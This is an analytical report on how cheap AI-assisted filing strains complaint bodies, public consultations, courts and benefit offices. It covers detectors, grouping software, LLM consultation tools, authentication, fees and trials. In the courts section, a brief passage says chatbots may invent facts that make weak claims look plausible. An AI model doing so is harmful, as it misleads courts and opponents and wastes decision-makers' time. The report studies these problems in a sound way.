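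People can also evade detection deliberately. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors on 642 abstracts of academic papers and on versions rewritten by a language model. Neither detector flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. When the model had only polished an abstract, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers ran the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program sold for disguising AI prose, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer.

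Academic abstracts differ from complaints, and Desai and colleagues tested a newer version of Pangram, but the incentives would be the same at a complaints desk. A tenant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a true account of a leaking roof has no reason to hide it and may well be flagged, while a firm that files 5,000 claims a month can pay for a humanizer to avoid detection.

Using two detectors does not settle doubtful cases either. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran 1,000 articles through Pangram and GPTZero, which gave different results for 118. Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI and GPTZero labelled them as human.

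### Why authorship says little about merit

Even a perfect detector would show a caseworker only how someone produced the text, not whether the complaint, such as a leaking roof, is true. If the 1,620 correctly flagged filings failed as often as the AI-looking lawsuits in Cohen-Sasson's study (61.1%), about 630 would survive, and a body that rejected every flagged filing would reject those too.

The law often makes authorship irrelevant as well. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, notes that the US Administrative Procedure Act only requires a commenter to be a "person", who can submit a comment regardless of who or what drafted it. The essay suggests that it may be unfair for officials to read AI-drafted comments more sceptically.

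Detection is more useful for tracking whether AI use is rising. For that purpose, an ombudsman can tolerate some errors in individual cases if the error rate is known and roughly constant. Caseworkers can also use a flag as a reminder to check that the cited judgments exist, although they ought to do that with human filings too. Neither use reduces the number of submissions or the time needed to read them.

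### Grouping near-identical texts

Software that groups similar texts deals with large numbers of submissions. It lets staff read a form letter once, however many people sent it. A standard method, MinHash, first breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words. With runs of three words, the sentence "The bank refused to refund my stolen money" gives six runs, from "The bank refused" to "my stolen money". The similarity of two texts *A* and *B* is

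similarity = runs found in both *A* and *B* ÷ runs found in either

If someone changes "stolen" to "missing", two of the six runs change. The two versions then share four of eight distinct runs, so they are 50% similar. In a 200-word letter, the same change would affect three of 198 runs and the versions would be 97% similar, so the software would group them together.

Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, or about 900 trillion pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons by giving each text a short numerical signature. To build the signature, the software puts all possible runs in a random order, records which of the text's runs comes first, and repeats this with many different orders. The chance that two texts have the same first run equals their similarity,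 so the software needs to compare only texts whose signatures partly match.

A chatbot can easily defeat this method. "A thief emptied my account and the bank will not pay me back" makes the same complaint as the example above but shares no run with it, so their similarity is zero. Brookings warned in ChatGPT's early months that more varied comments would strain agencies' grouping tools.

Newer software can compare texts by meaning, using a language model to convert each one into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This method would group the two complaints about stolen money together, but it would also include a third from someone who had never heard of the campaign, so similar meaning does not prove coordination. This hardly matters to an agency that has to answer arguments, because one answer serves all three, but it matters a great deal to a council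 that wants to know how many residents object independently.

Grouping can also hide a personal fact that someone adds to a form letter. Spangher and colleagues took the arguments from one representative comment in each group. If 500 people send the same letter about a clinic and one adds that the nearest alternative has closed, the software may group her letter with the rest, and staff may never see her sentence. A program could reduce this risk by showing staff where each letter differs from the template.

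### Having a language model read the submissions

Agencies have sorted comments for decades. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven US federal agencies that now report using AI to help sort comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral.

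Language models are good at identifying whether a comment supports or opposes a rule. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models identified the commenter's position correctly in 91% to 96% of the comments that a person had also labelled.

They were much worse at identifying the main argument. Using nutrition experts' 17 categories, the best model matched the human label 70% of the time and the worst 41%. When the models could invent their own categories, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of the comments. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because a shopkeeper's letter about spoiled vegetables concerns both waste and the burden on small businesses. But an official who sees only one model's summary will not know that another would have organised the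 same letters differently.

The British government has tested a similar tool on a much larger scale. Its Incubator for AI, a unit that builds software for departments, developed Consult to analyse public consultations. Consult proposes themes for each question, officials edit them, and a language model assigns themes to every response. The unit's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a trial in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits.

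The evaluation scores agreement with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. If *P* is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts and *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found, then

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer and Consult finds only A, precision (*P*) is 1, recall (*R*) is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. Consult's F1 averaged 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while two reviewers of the same answers averaged 0.710 when compared with each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of answers. Consult's F1 was almost the same for answers from people with and without a disability.

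These results probably overstate the tool's accuracy, because reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own and spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer. People in a hurry tend to accept plausible suggestions. When reviewers made changes, they added about three themes for every one they removed, so Consult more often missed a theme than assigned a wrong one. It also did worse at first on answers sent through a campaign website, scoring 0.42 and 0.46 when compared with two reviewers. In a later round with a single reviewer, it scored about 0.86, and the evaluation does not explain the increase.

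The Department for Transport used a stronger design to evaluate its own tool. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* compared the tool with people who could not see its output as well as with people who could, and found the tool accurate.

The savings can be very large. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) reports that Consult, the government's AI tool, sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. That is under two seconds per response, so they must have checked a sample or skimmed. The government also said the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because matching either group counted as agreement.

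Some designs make checking easier. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (*Traceable by Design*, 2026) built a system that attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it finds, and used it on 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation. An official can click on a topic and see whether the quotation supports it, but cannot use the quotations to find what the system overlooked. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes CommentNEPA, which sorts comments from American environmental reviews into groups that experts can correct as they work.

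Spangher and colleagues worry that a summary could reduce the public's views to legal and procedural language. When they asked models to suggest changes to proposed rules, about 60% of one model's points were procedural, compared with 16% of those in real comments, and arguments from personal experience almost disappeared. This evidence is indirect, because a model that summarises real letters can draw on the experiences people describe in them, but it does show which details officials should look for when they check a summary.

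Officials could also misuse such a tool on purpose. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer quoted by GovExec, fears that they could tell a model to discard every comment that mentions race. Publishing the instructions and the full set of comments would let outsiders check for this.

Summaries help with long submissions as well as large numbers of them, but they are safer in consultations than in courts. A consultation loses little if a model misses one of 400 complaints about parking. But the German claimant's whole case in the earlier example may depend on the sentence on page 212 that mentions an illness.

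### Checking who sent a submission

Authentication means checking that the person named on a submission exists, is who they say they are and agreed to it. Methods differ in which of these they prove. Authentication also limits the number of filings by making it harder to invent people or file repeatedly without being detected.

| Check | What it proves | Whom it may exclude | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
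| Email confirmation | Somebody controls the mailbox | People without email | One sender opens many mailboxes |
| Code sent to a phone | Somebody controls the number | People without their own mobile | A firm asks its customers for the code |
| Digital identity | A named, registered person approved the submission | People without the right documents or device, and anyone who needs anonymity | A person approves text without reading it |
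| Proof of being a unique person | One real person sent it and has not used up their allowance | People who cannot or will not enrol | People lend or sell their credential |

An emailed confirmation link is cheap and would stop a campaign from using a stranger's real address without the stranger noticing. It would also exclude submissions from genuine supporters who never click. Only two of the 172 people the South Coast air district contacted confirmed their emails, and at that rate about 230 of the 20,000 emails would have counted. More people would presumably respond to a link that arrived seconds after they pressed "send".

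Digital identity is much stronger. The state, or a bank acting under state rules, checks a person's documents once, and the person then logs in to public services with a card or an app. The service can automatically limit how many submissions each person makes and fill in details it already holds. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity login to the most exposed services. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and it is compulsory in four of the 12 countries they surveyed, including South Korea.

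The survey included South Korea's civil courts even though they require proof of identity, because submissions there had become more complex, not more numerous. Identity checks don't limit what a verified person can send, even if it runs to 300 pages. Nobody has yet measured how much digital identity reduces flooding.

Requiring people to identify themselves also ends the anonymity that California's local meetings and Australia's information requests allow. A digital credential that proves someone is a unique person without naming them is meant to solve this. An issuer checks once that the person is real and has not enrolled before, then gives them the credential. Cryptography uses it to produce a different code for each service, and the code for a given service stays the same every time. A council could recognise a second comment from the same resident without learning their identity. The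 scheme works only if people trust the issuer, and it cannot stop someone from selling the use of their credential for £5.

Anonymity is becoming harder to keep. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. People who have published little are much harder to identify. But a regulator that promises whistleblowers confidentiality should think carefully before pasting their letters into a chatbot.

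### Consent for an agent

People already authorise solicitors, adult children and claims firms to deal with institutions for them. An AI agent needs the same kind of permission in a form that software can check. Suppose a tenant wants an agent to complain about damp. She logs in to the ombudsman's website with her digital identity and approves a permission that names the agent, covers one complaint about one flat, and expires in three months. It lets the agent send documents but not accept a settlement. The website issues a digital key, which the agent must include with each message, and the tenant can cancel the key at any time.

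The ombudsman then knows whose case it is, what the agent may do and whom to contact if something goes wrong. It could also set limits on the agent's operator. Regulations.gov, the main US site for public comments, had part of this system when Brookings described it. Organisations that submitted comments in bulk needed a key, which the government could revoke, and could send at most 50 comments a minute or 500 an hour. At 500 an hour, a campaign the size of the South Coast one could still have finished in 40 hours. The key identified only the organisation and did not show that each named person had agreed.

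A permission shows that the tenant authorised the agent, but it doesn't show that she read what the agent sent. People click through consent screens, and a credit repair firm's customers will approve almost anything that might remove a debt. Sending the tenant the final text and waiting for her approval would be a better safeguard, especially when she could be penalised for mistakes in it. This extra step would remove some of the convenience that led her to use an agent.

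### Fees, caps and page limits

A fee reduces the number of filings, but Britain's tribunal fees showed that it can deter a strong claim for a small sum more than a weak claim for a large one. A fee also doesn't limit the length of each filing, and in many places the law forbids charging people who apply for welfare.

A cap on filings per person works best when a few people send a large share of the filings. Suppose 10,000 complaints come from 2,000 people, one of whom sent 3,000. A cap of ten would remove at least 2,990. If 10,000 people send one complaint each, the same cap removes none. AI seems to produce more filings spread across many people, at least in American federal courts, where most complaints that looked AI-written came from people who had not appeared in the sample before. A cap may also be unlawful, as the ruling on the Austrian data protection authority suggests.

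Kingsley Napley's *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026), by a lawyer who investigates cases for professional regulators, suggests setting a word limit on the first complaint and letting staff ask for more. If 10,000 complaints average eight pages and each page takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes about 2,670 hours. A two-page limit cuts the first reading to about 670 hours. If staff then ask a quarter of the complainants for the other six pages, they spend another 500 hours reading but still save about 1,500 overall.

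The saving depends on whether people put the important facts in the first two pages. Many find it harder to write briefly than at length, although a chatbot can easily shorten a text for them. Kingsley Napley's evidence that complaints have grown longer is anecdotal, and the article does not report a trial of word limits. An institution could run one cheaply by applying a limit to half of its complainants and comparing how many decisions it later has to correct in each group.

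### Forms and payments without an application

A structured form has fields for specific facts, such as the decision in dispute, its date and the remedy the person wants. Software can then reject an impossible date, find a duplicate or match the case to existing records before anyone reads it. This reduces the work per case but may increase the number of cases, because a clear form is also easier for an AI agent to complete. A form can omit facts its designers did not anticipate, so it needs at least one free-text box. Unless that box has a length limit, people will paste long chatbot-written text into it.

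An institution that already holds the necessary facts may not need an application. A tax office that knows a family's income and the ages of its children can work out a benefit and pay it. The office then has no applications to process for that benefit, and claimants are spared most of the work. This would not work for a complaint about damp in a home, because no database records the condition of the walls.

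Automatic payment costs more because difficult applications keep some eligible people from being paid. In the invented example at the start, 40,000 people had a valid £200 claim, but only 8,000 won when filing was hard. Paying everyone would cost £8 million instead of £1.6 million. Governments that set budgets by past take-up, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does according to Schmitz and colleagues, would have to find the extra money or reduce the benefit. AI could lead to the same cost more slowly by helping the other 32,000 people apply.

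### AI in triage and decisions

Triage means sorting submissions by urgency, type or apparent merit before anyone decides them. It can stop urgent cases from waiting behind the rest, though it does not reduce the number of cases. Suppose 500 of 10,000 complaints come from people who are about to lose their homes, and a model identifies 90% of them. Staff reach 450 quickly, but the other 50 join the ordinary queue, marked as non-urgent. Checking a random sample of that queue each week would find some of them.

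Chatbots will also learn, or users will tell each other, which words move a case forward. If a triage tool ranks complaints by tone, they will soon all sound desperate, and tone will no longer show which are urgent. A tool that checks for an eviction date and a copy of the notice is harder to mislead, though someone could still invent the date and forge the notice.

Kingsley Napley goes further and proposes that software identify low-priority complaints before a human sees them. That is riskier than sorting by urgency, because if no one ever reads the low-priority complaints, the software has in effect rejected them.

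Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by legislation that also protects the person's interests. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a triage score that caseworkers almost always follow might count as a decision, even if an official signs the letter.

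A court reviewing a rule made by an American agency will ask whether the agency connected the evidence to its conclusion by reasoning that the judges can follow. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, told the panel covered by GovExec that this could be difficult to show when nobody knows how a model reached its result. The problem is smaller if the model only sorts comments and officials write their own reasons.

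Routine cases with fixed rules are the best candidates for automation. If a benefit depends on age, income and residence, ordinary software can check all three and explain the result without a language model. An authority could let the software approve clear cases and send every possible refusal to a caseworker. Mistaken approvals cost money, but someone wrongly refused may be unable to pay rent and may not know how to challenge the decision.

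Authorities have little independent evidence of how well AI agents handle more complex work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues examined about 1,300 papers that describe tests for AI agents. No test combined realistic public administration tasks, linked together as in a real procedure, with results for accuracy, cost and fairness. Agents might still do the work well, but a good score on an existing test is a poor reason to trust them with somebody's benefits.

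An authority can build a better test from its own files. It could run the agent on several thousand closed cases without showing it the outcomes, then have experienced caseworkers review every case where the agent and the original decision differ, without knowing which answer was the agent's. The sample should include decisions that a tribunal later overturned, because otherwise the agent would score well by repeating the authority's old mistakes.

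## Who gains and who loses when filing is cheap

An authority has to decide what a fair result is before it can judge whether AI has made its results fairer. Suppose two tenants of the same landlord have the same damp problem. Fairness could mean that both complaints succeed if the landlord neglected the damp, or that both tenants get the same remedy however well each writes. It could also mean that a decision comes while repairs can still help, or that each side can see and answer what the other has said.

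Easier filing can serve one of these aims and damage another. A chatbot may help a tenant make a valid claim that she would not otherwise have made, but everyone behind her in the queue waits longer, and a landlord who receives 20 such letters may answer them badly.

### The case for obstacles

Economists have an old argument for making benefits harder to claim. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) consider a government that wants to help people in need but cannot tell who they are. It can impose what they call an "ordeal", a burden that benefits nobody, and see who still applies.

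In their example, a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, and the ordeal of applying lowers either person's wellbeing by 11. The needier person applies, for a net gain of 89, but the other does not, because applying would mean a net loss of 1. They suggest that the tedious procedures of many welfare programmes may sort people in this way. If a chatbot reduced the burden of applying from 11 to 2, both would apply, and officials would need another way to tell them apart.

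The argument depends on who finds the obstacle hard. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. They think requiring menial work at low wages might meet this condition, because someone with few alternatives gives up little by doing it, while someone with hidden earnings would lose them. A 20-page form may burden the intended recipients more if the people who most need the benefit are also the worst at filling in forms.

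### When disability offices closed

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out*, tested the theory on American disability benefits. The Social Security Administration has some 1,230 local offices, which help people apply but do not decide who is disabled enough to qualify. It closed 118 after 2000. Each closure made applying harder without changing who was eligible.

The agency did not close offices at random, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications in the two groups had moved in parallel before the closures. Afterwards, in the areas that had lost an office, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The effect lasted at least two years.

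If the obstacle had kept out mainly undeserving applicants, awards would have fallen by less than applications. The share of applications that succeeded changed by a factor of

(1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

so it fell by about 7%. The absolute numbers make the same point. In a typical postal area, each quarter brought 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards, which suggests that almost four in five of the missing applicants would have qualified. In the comparison areas, about 55% of applicants did. The calculation assumes that the closures did not harm the chances of people who still applied, for instance by leaving them without help on the forms.

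Applications fell most among people with moderately severe conditions. They fell by 34% among people the agency would reject at first but accept on appeal, 5% among those it would never accept, and 3% among the most severely disabled. They also fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates.

People behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, although the average applicant had earned only about $15,000 a year. Time alone can hardly explain that, so the paperwork must have burdened them in some other way, such as through worry or mental effort.

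Other studies that Deshpande and Li discuss support the older theory. In Indonesia, requiring people to apply for welfare in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, kept out mainly better-off households. In the United States, help with applying for food stamps brought in people who were healthier and entitled to smaller payments than existing recipients. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives the opposite result if the ordeal takes mental effort instead of time. A well-paid person loses more earnings by spending an hour in a queue, but a confusing form is harder for someone with little schooling.

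Whether the closures were worthwhile also depends on whom society wants to help. Deshpande and Li estimate that, by the government's own standard of disability, the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the closures did more good than harm.

These results suggest that institutions could do harm by restoring the obstacles AI has removed. Chatbots mostly reduce the effort of reading and writing, and that kind of effort seems to exclude the wrong people. A longer or more technical form would barely slow down anyone with a chatbot, so nearly all the burden would fall on people without one. A fee would still deter chatbot users, but the UNISON case showed that fees can also keep out people with good claims. A short in-person appointment resembles the Indonesian ordeal and might select better,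 but it would exclude people who are too ill to travel.

### Access to courts and what courts deliver

Arbel thinks wider access to courts could make the courts' work worse. Judges have limited hours, so when cases increase, judges and legislators try to reduce them by raising fees, tightening filing rules or narrowing rights. Arbel compares this response to a thermostat that turns on the cooling when a room gets too warm.

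Congress and the Supreme Court have made some claims harder to bring or win. After prisoners' lawsuits surged in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to complete the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. In 2013 the Supreme Court chose a stricter test for workers who say an employer retaliated against them, partly because an easier one might encourage frivolous claims. Research Arbel cites found that the Court's 2007 and 2009 decisions requiring complaints to be plausible had little effect on filings except those of people without lawyers. People who can go to court for the first time because of AI could therefore find that the rights they want to enforce have been narrowed.

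Stricter filing rules may also stop working. They rely on the idea that a person who makes the effort to write a detailed complaint probably believes in it. A chatbot can produce the detail without that effort, and may invent facts that make a weak claim look plausible. Arbel expects courts to respond by tightening the rules again.

Arbel's preferred remedy is for courts to use AI themselves, with a judge still responsible for the decision. The AI could summarise filings or answer plain questions, such as whether a brief mentions a meeting in Switzerland, and the judge would check any answer that mattered. Arbel rejects most of the alternatives. Bans on AI would hurt the people with the most to gain from it, and disclosure will mean little once everyone uses it. More money would help, but even if the government abolished civil legal aid and gave its $2.7 billion to the federal courts, their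 budget would grow by only about 30%.

Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, writes in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025) that poor and middle-class Americans often cannot pay $200 an hour for a divorce or an eviction case, and that decades of calls for lawyers to work for free have not met the need. He would license paralegals and social workers to handle simple matters, and have judges or clerks ask about the basic facts instead of waiting for each side to present them. One Californian small-claims system he cites took an average of 57 days to bring a case to trial and handled about 5,000 cases a year in a single courtroom.

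Bibas sees AI as another source of cheap help, and believes it is probably already better than most people acting alone. He would rely on the existing rule that lets judges punish filers who fail to check their facts and citations. He would keep human lawyers closely involved in serious criminal cases, and perhaps in divorce and custody disputes.

Bibas and Arbel agree that courts should use AI and that bans are a mistake, but they disagree about which shortage matters most. Bibas is most concerned about the shortage of affordable help, so he sees cheaper drafting as a gain even if it is imperfect. Arbel thinks judges' attention is the more important shortage, and cheaper drafting uses up more of it. Bibas's simpler procedures would partly address Arbel's concern, because a judge who can settle a dispute with a few questions can hear more of them. But Bibas does not estimate how many more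 cases cheap help would bring. His reliance on penalties also looks optimistic, since American judges have seldom fined people who represent themselves.

Arbel says readers should consider the essay's central claim disproved if AI has had no noticeable effect on litigation within five to eight years of its publication. American federal lawsuits filed without lawyers have nearly doubled, which fits the claim so far, but courts have not yet tightened their rules in the way Arbel fears.

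### Waiting behind new claims

Suppose a tribunal decides 10 cases a week in the order they arrive. It receives 10 a week and has 20 waiting, so a new claimant waits two weeks. Then chatbots become popular, and claims rise to 15 a week. The queue grows by five cases a week and reaches 120 after 20 weeks. A claimant who would have filed even without a chatbot now waits 12 weeks instead of two.

Her wait is the same whether the added claims are good or bad, provided that both kinds take equally long to decide. But the number of people who get what they are owed does depend on whether the added claims are good. The table shows the tribunal's decisions once it reaches the new mix of cases.

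| The five added claims | Valid claims among the 15 | Valid claims upheld each week |
|---|---|---|
| None valid | 5 | 3.3 |
| Half valid | 7.5 | 5 |
| All valid | 10 | 6.7 |

With a fixed number of judges, more valid claims succeed each week only if the added claims are stronger than the old ones. If they are equally strong, the tribunal still upholds five a week and everyone waits longer. The queue also holds far more valid claims than before, which is a reason to hire more judges that would not exist if the claims were hopeless.

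The wait also depends on how quickly staff can recognise a bad claim, which is harder when the prose is polished. If the five added claims were hopeless and each took a tenth of the usual time to reject, they would use only half a slot a week. After 20 weeks, the tenant would wait three weeks instead of 12.

Deshpande and Li's study contains evidence of displacement. In areas where the local office stayed open but took in applicants from a closed one, applications fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%, although residents had no further to travel than before. In the areas that lost an office, Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices and only 4% to the longer drive. The congestion was itself an obstacle, and it deterred people who would have qualified.

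### Bulk filing and the cost of answering

Companies can use the same tools against individuals. Arbel notes that firms that buy unpaid debts seldom sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000, because smaller sums aren't worth the trouble of filing. Suppose a firm holds 10,000 debts of $400 and expects to recover an average of $200 from each lawsuit. If a suit costs $300, it files none, but if software cuts the cost to $100, it files all 10,000. Individuals decide separately and have different filing costs, whereas one decision by this firm brings 10,000 cases to court. If one debt in ten is already paid or belongs to somebody else, 1,000 people face a lawsuit over money they do not owe.

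A defendant who never replies to a claim usually loses by default, so a mistake in the claim may pass unnoticed. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026), by the legal charity JUSTICE, cites a 30% rise in county court claims in England and Wales between the last quarters of 2022 and 2025. JUSTICE says it cannot show that AI caused the rise, which began from a low point after the pandemic. The total includes claims by creditors as well as by people with grievances, so it does not show which group has gained more from cheap filing.

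Software used by courts can protect people who do not reply to a claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool that checks whether a creditor's papers meet each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relies on (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). In a controlled study with 66 law students, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that involved searching many documents. The students had more time and resources than court staff do. Stanford University (2026) says its researchers are now piloting the tool. The tool is close to what Arbel recommends, except that it helps the party who never filed anything.

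Respondents who do answer a complaint have to pay to do so. Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, describes working at a Minneapolis firm that defended clients against complaints apparently assembled from templates and AI. The lawyers had to check every citation and address every claim, because a party can lose the right to contest a point it ignores. This is one person's experience, and the account includes no figures.

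The duty to answer a claim gives weak claims a value they would not otherwise have. A landlord with one flat, for example, might receive a £600 claim with a 10% chance of success. A solicitor would charge £800, which the landlord could not recover. Fighting would cost an expected £800 + 0.1 × £600 = £860, so paying the whole claim is cheaper. An insurer whose software drafts a defence for £20 would expect to spend £80 fighting the same claim, and could refuse any higher demand. The landlord could also use a chatbot, but would have to trust it or pay someone to check it.

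When both sides use AI, whoever has to decide between them has more to read. Etherington (2026), in *The "Inequality of Arms" Problem*, makes this point about regulators of professionals, who receive long submissions from both the complainant and the person under investigation. Either side can answer a regulator's letter within minutes, but the regulator still has to consider each reply fairly. Etherington advises regulators to give less weight to style and more to documents from the time of the events, and to question people directly. This should also help regulators treat similar claims alike, because good writing would no longer outweigh good evidence.

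### Who has the tools

The best survey of users comes from Britain. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, written with the Administrative Fairness Lab, reports on 3,287 people questioned between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had recently had a legal dispute, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. The figure was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although the age groups had legal problems about equally often. Users were also more likely to be men and to have a job.

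Chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on a chatbot alone. They were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), so chatbots may be replacing some lawyers, or reaching people who could not afford one. JUSTICE concludes that the gap may be widening for women, older people and those without work. The survey was online, so it missed people who never go online, and they are probably worse off still.

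JUSTICE's published summaries give no figures by income, education or language, and American evidence on income and education is indirect and mixed. Liang and colleagues found that AI text in financial complaints was slightly more common in less educated areas, but federal lawsuits filed without lawyers grew fastest among people who could pay the filing fee. Cohen-Sasson points out that checking text for signs of AI can miss people who used it only for translation, which makes any benefit to people with poor English especially hard to see.

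The office closures suggest how such a gap can grow. Online disability applications rose by 14% after an office closed, mostly because more high-school graduates applied online, while people who had not finished high school were the most likely to stop applying.

People who have access to a chatbot may not get equally good help either. Bibas worries about a divide between the expensive legal software of large firms and the free tools everyone else uses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) criticises the standard tests of legal AI for assuming that a lawyer is asking the questions. A lawyer knows to mention the date of a notice, but a frightened tenant may leave it out, so two tenants with the same case could get different advice. JUSTICE cites evidence that chatbots give their least accurate answers to people who sound vulnerable.

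### Trials that measured results

The success rates of financial complaints and federal lawsuits that appear to be written with AI cannot show whether AI helps, because the people who used it may already have differed from everyone else. A trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the help.

Several experiments have measured only the quality of the text or advice. In a blind comparison that Arbel cites, 80% of 25 legal professionals preferred GPT-4's letter to an employer over a trained lawyer's. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who advise people on American benefits. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. According to Nava, which developed the tool, 125 caseworkers took part and the clients' questions were hypothetical, so no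 client won or lost a benefit.

A study of Arizona eviction cases followed tenants to the end of their cases, with discouraging results. Tenants received a link to a website where they could look up their case, find possible defences and have their answer to the landlord's claim filled in. The site used ordinary automation, not a language model. Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self Help Technologies* describes what appears to be the same project. The designers worked with evicted tenants and housing lawyers and translated everything into Spanish, so careless design is unlikely to explain the results.

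*Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025) reports that the self-help website for Arizona tenants did not change how many came to court or how their cases ended overall. But it made Hispanic tenants more likely to be ordered to leave, and made corporate landlords less likely to drop their cases against tenants.

The researchers suspect that the landlords reacted to tenants contesting their cases. Many corporate landlords file for eviction to collect rent, and settle once the tenant pays. A tenant who contests the case may provoke the landlord into seeking the property back, and may still lose. The researchers could not observe the landlords' reasons, and subgroup results are more likely than overall results to arise by chance. Even so, a study that counted only the answers tenants filed could have missed the harm.

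A chatbot might do better because it can explain when it is wiser to pay than to fight, or worse because it might encourage a tenant with a hopeless defence. None of these trials gave a chatbot to people with real disputes and followed their cases to a decision.

A larger test of help for tenants is under way in Los Angeles. Stanford University describes a randomised trial of a redesigned eviction notice, with text-message reminders and free online access to court papers. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a trial there that will record whether tenants file an answer, find a lawyer, lose by default, have the case dismissed or are ordered to leave. Tenants were due to receive the help between April and September 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2027.
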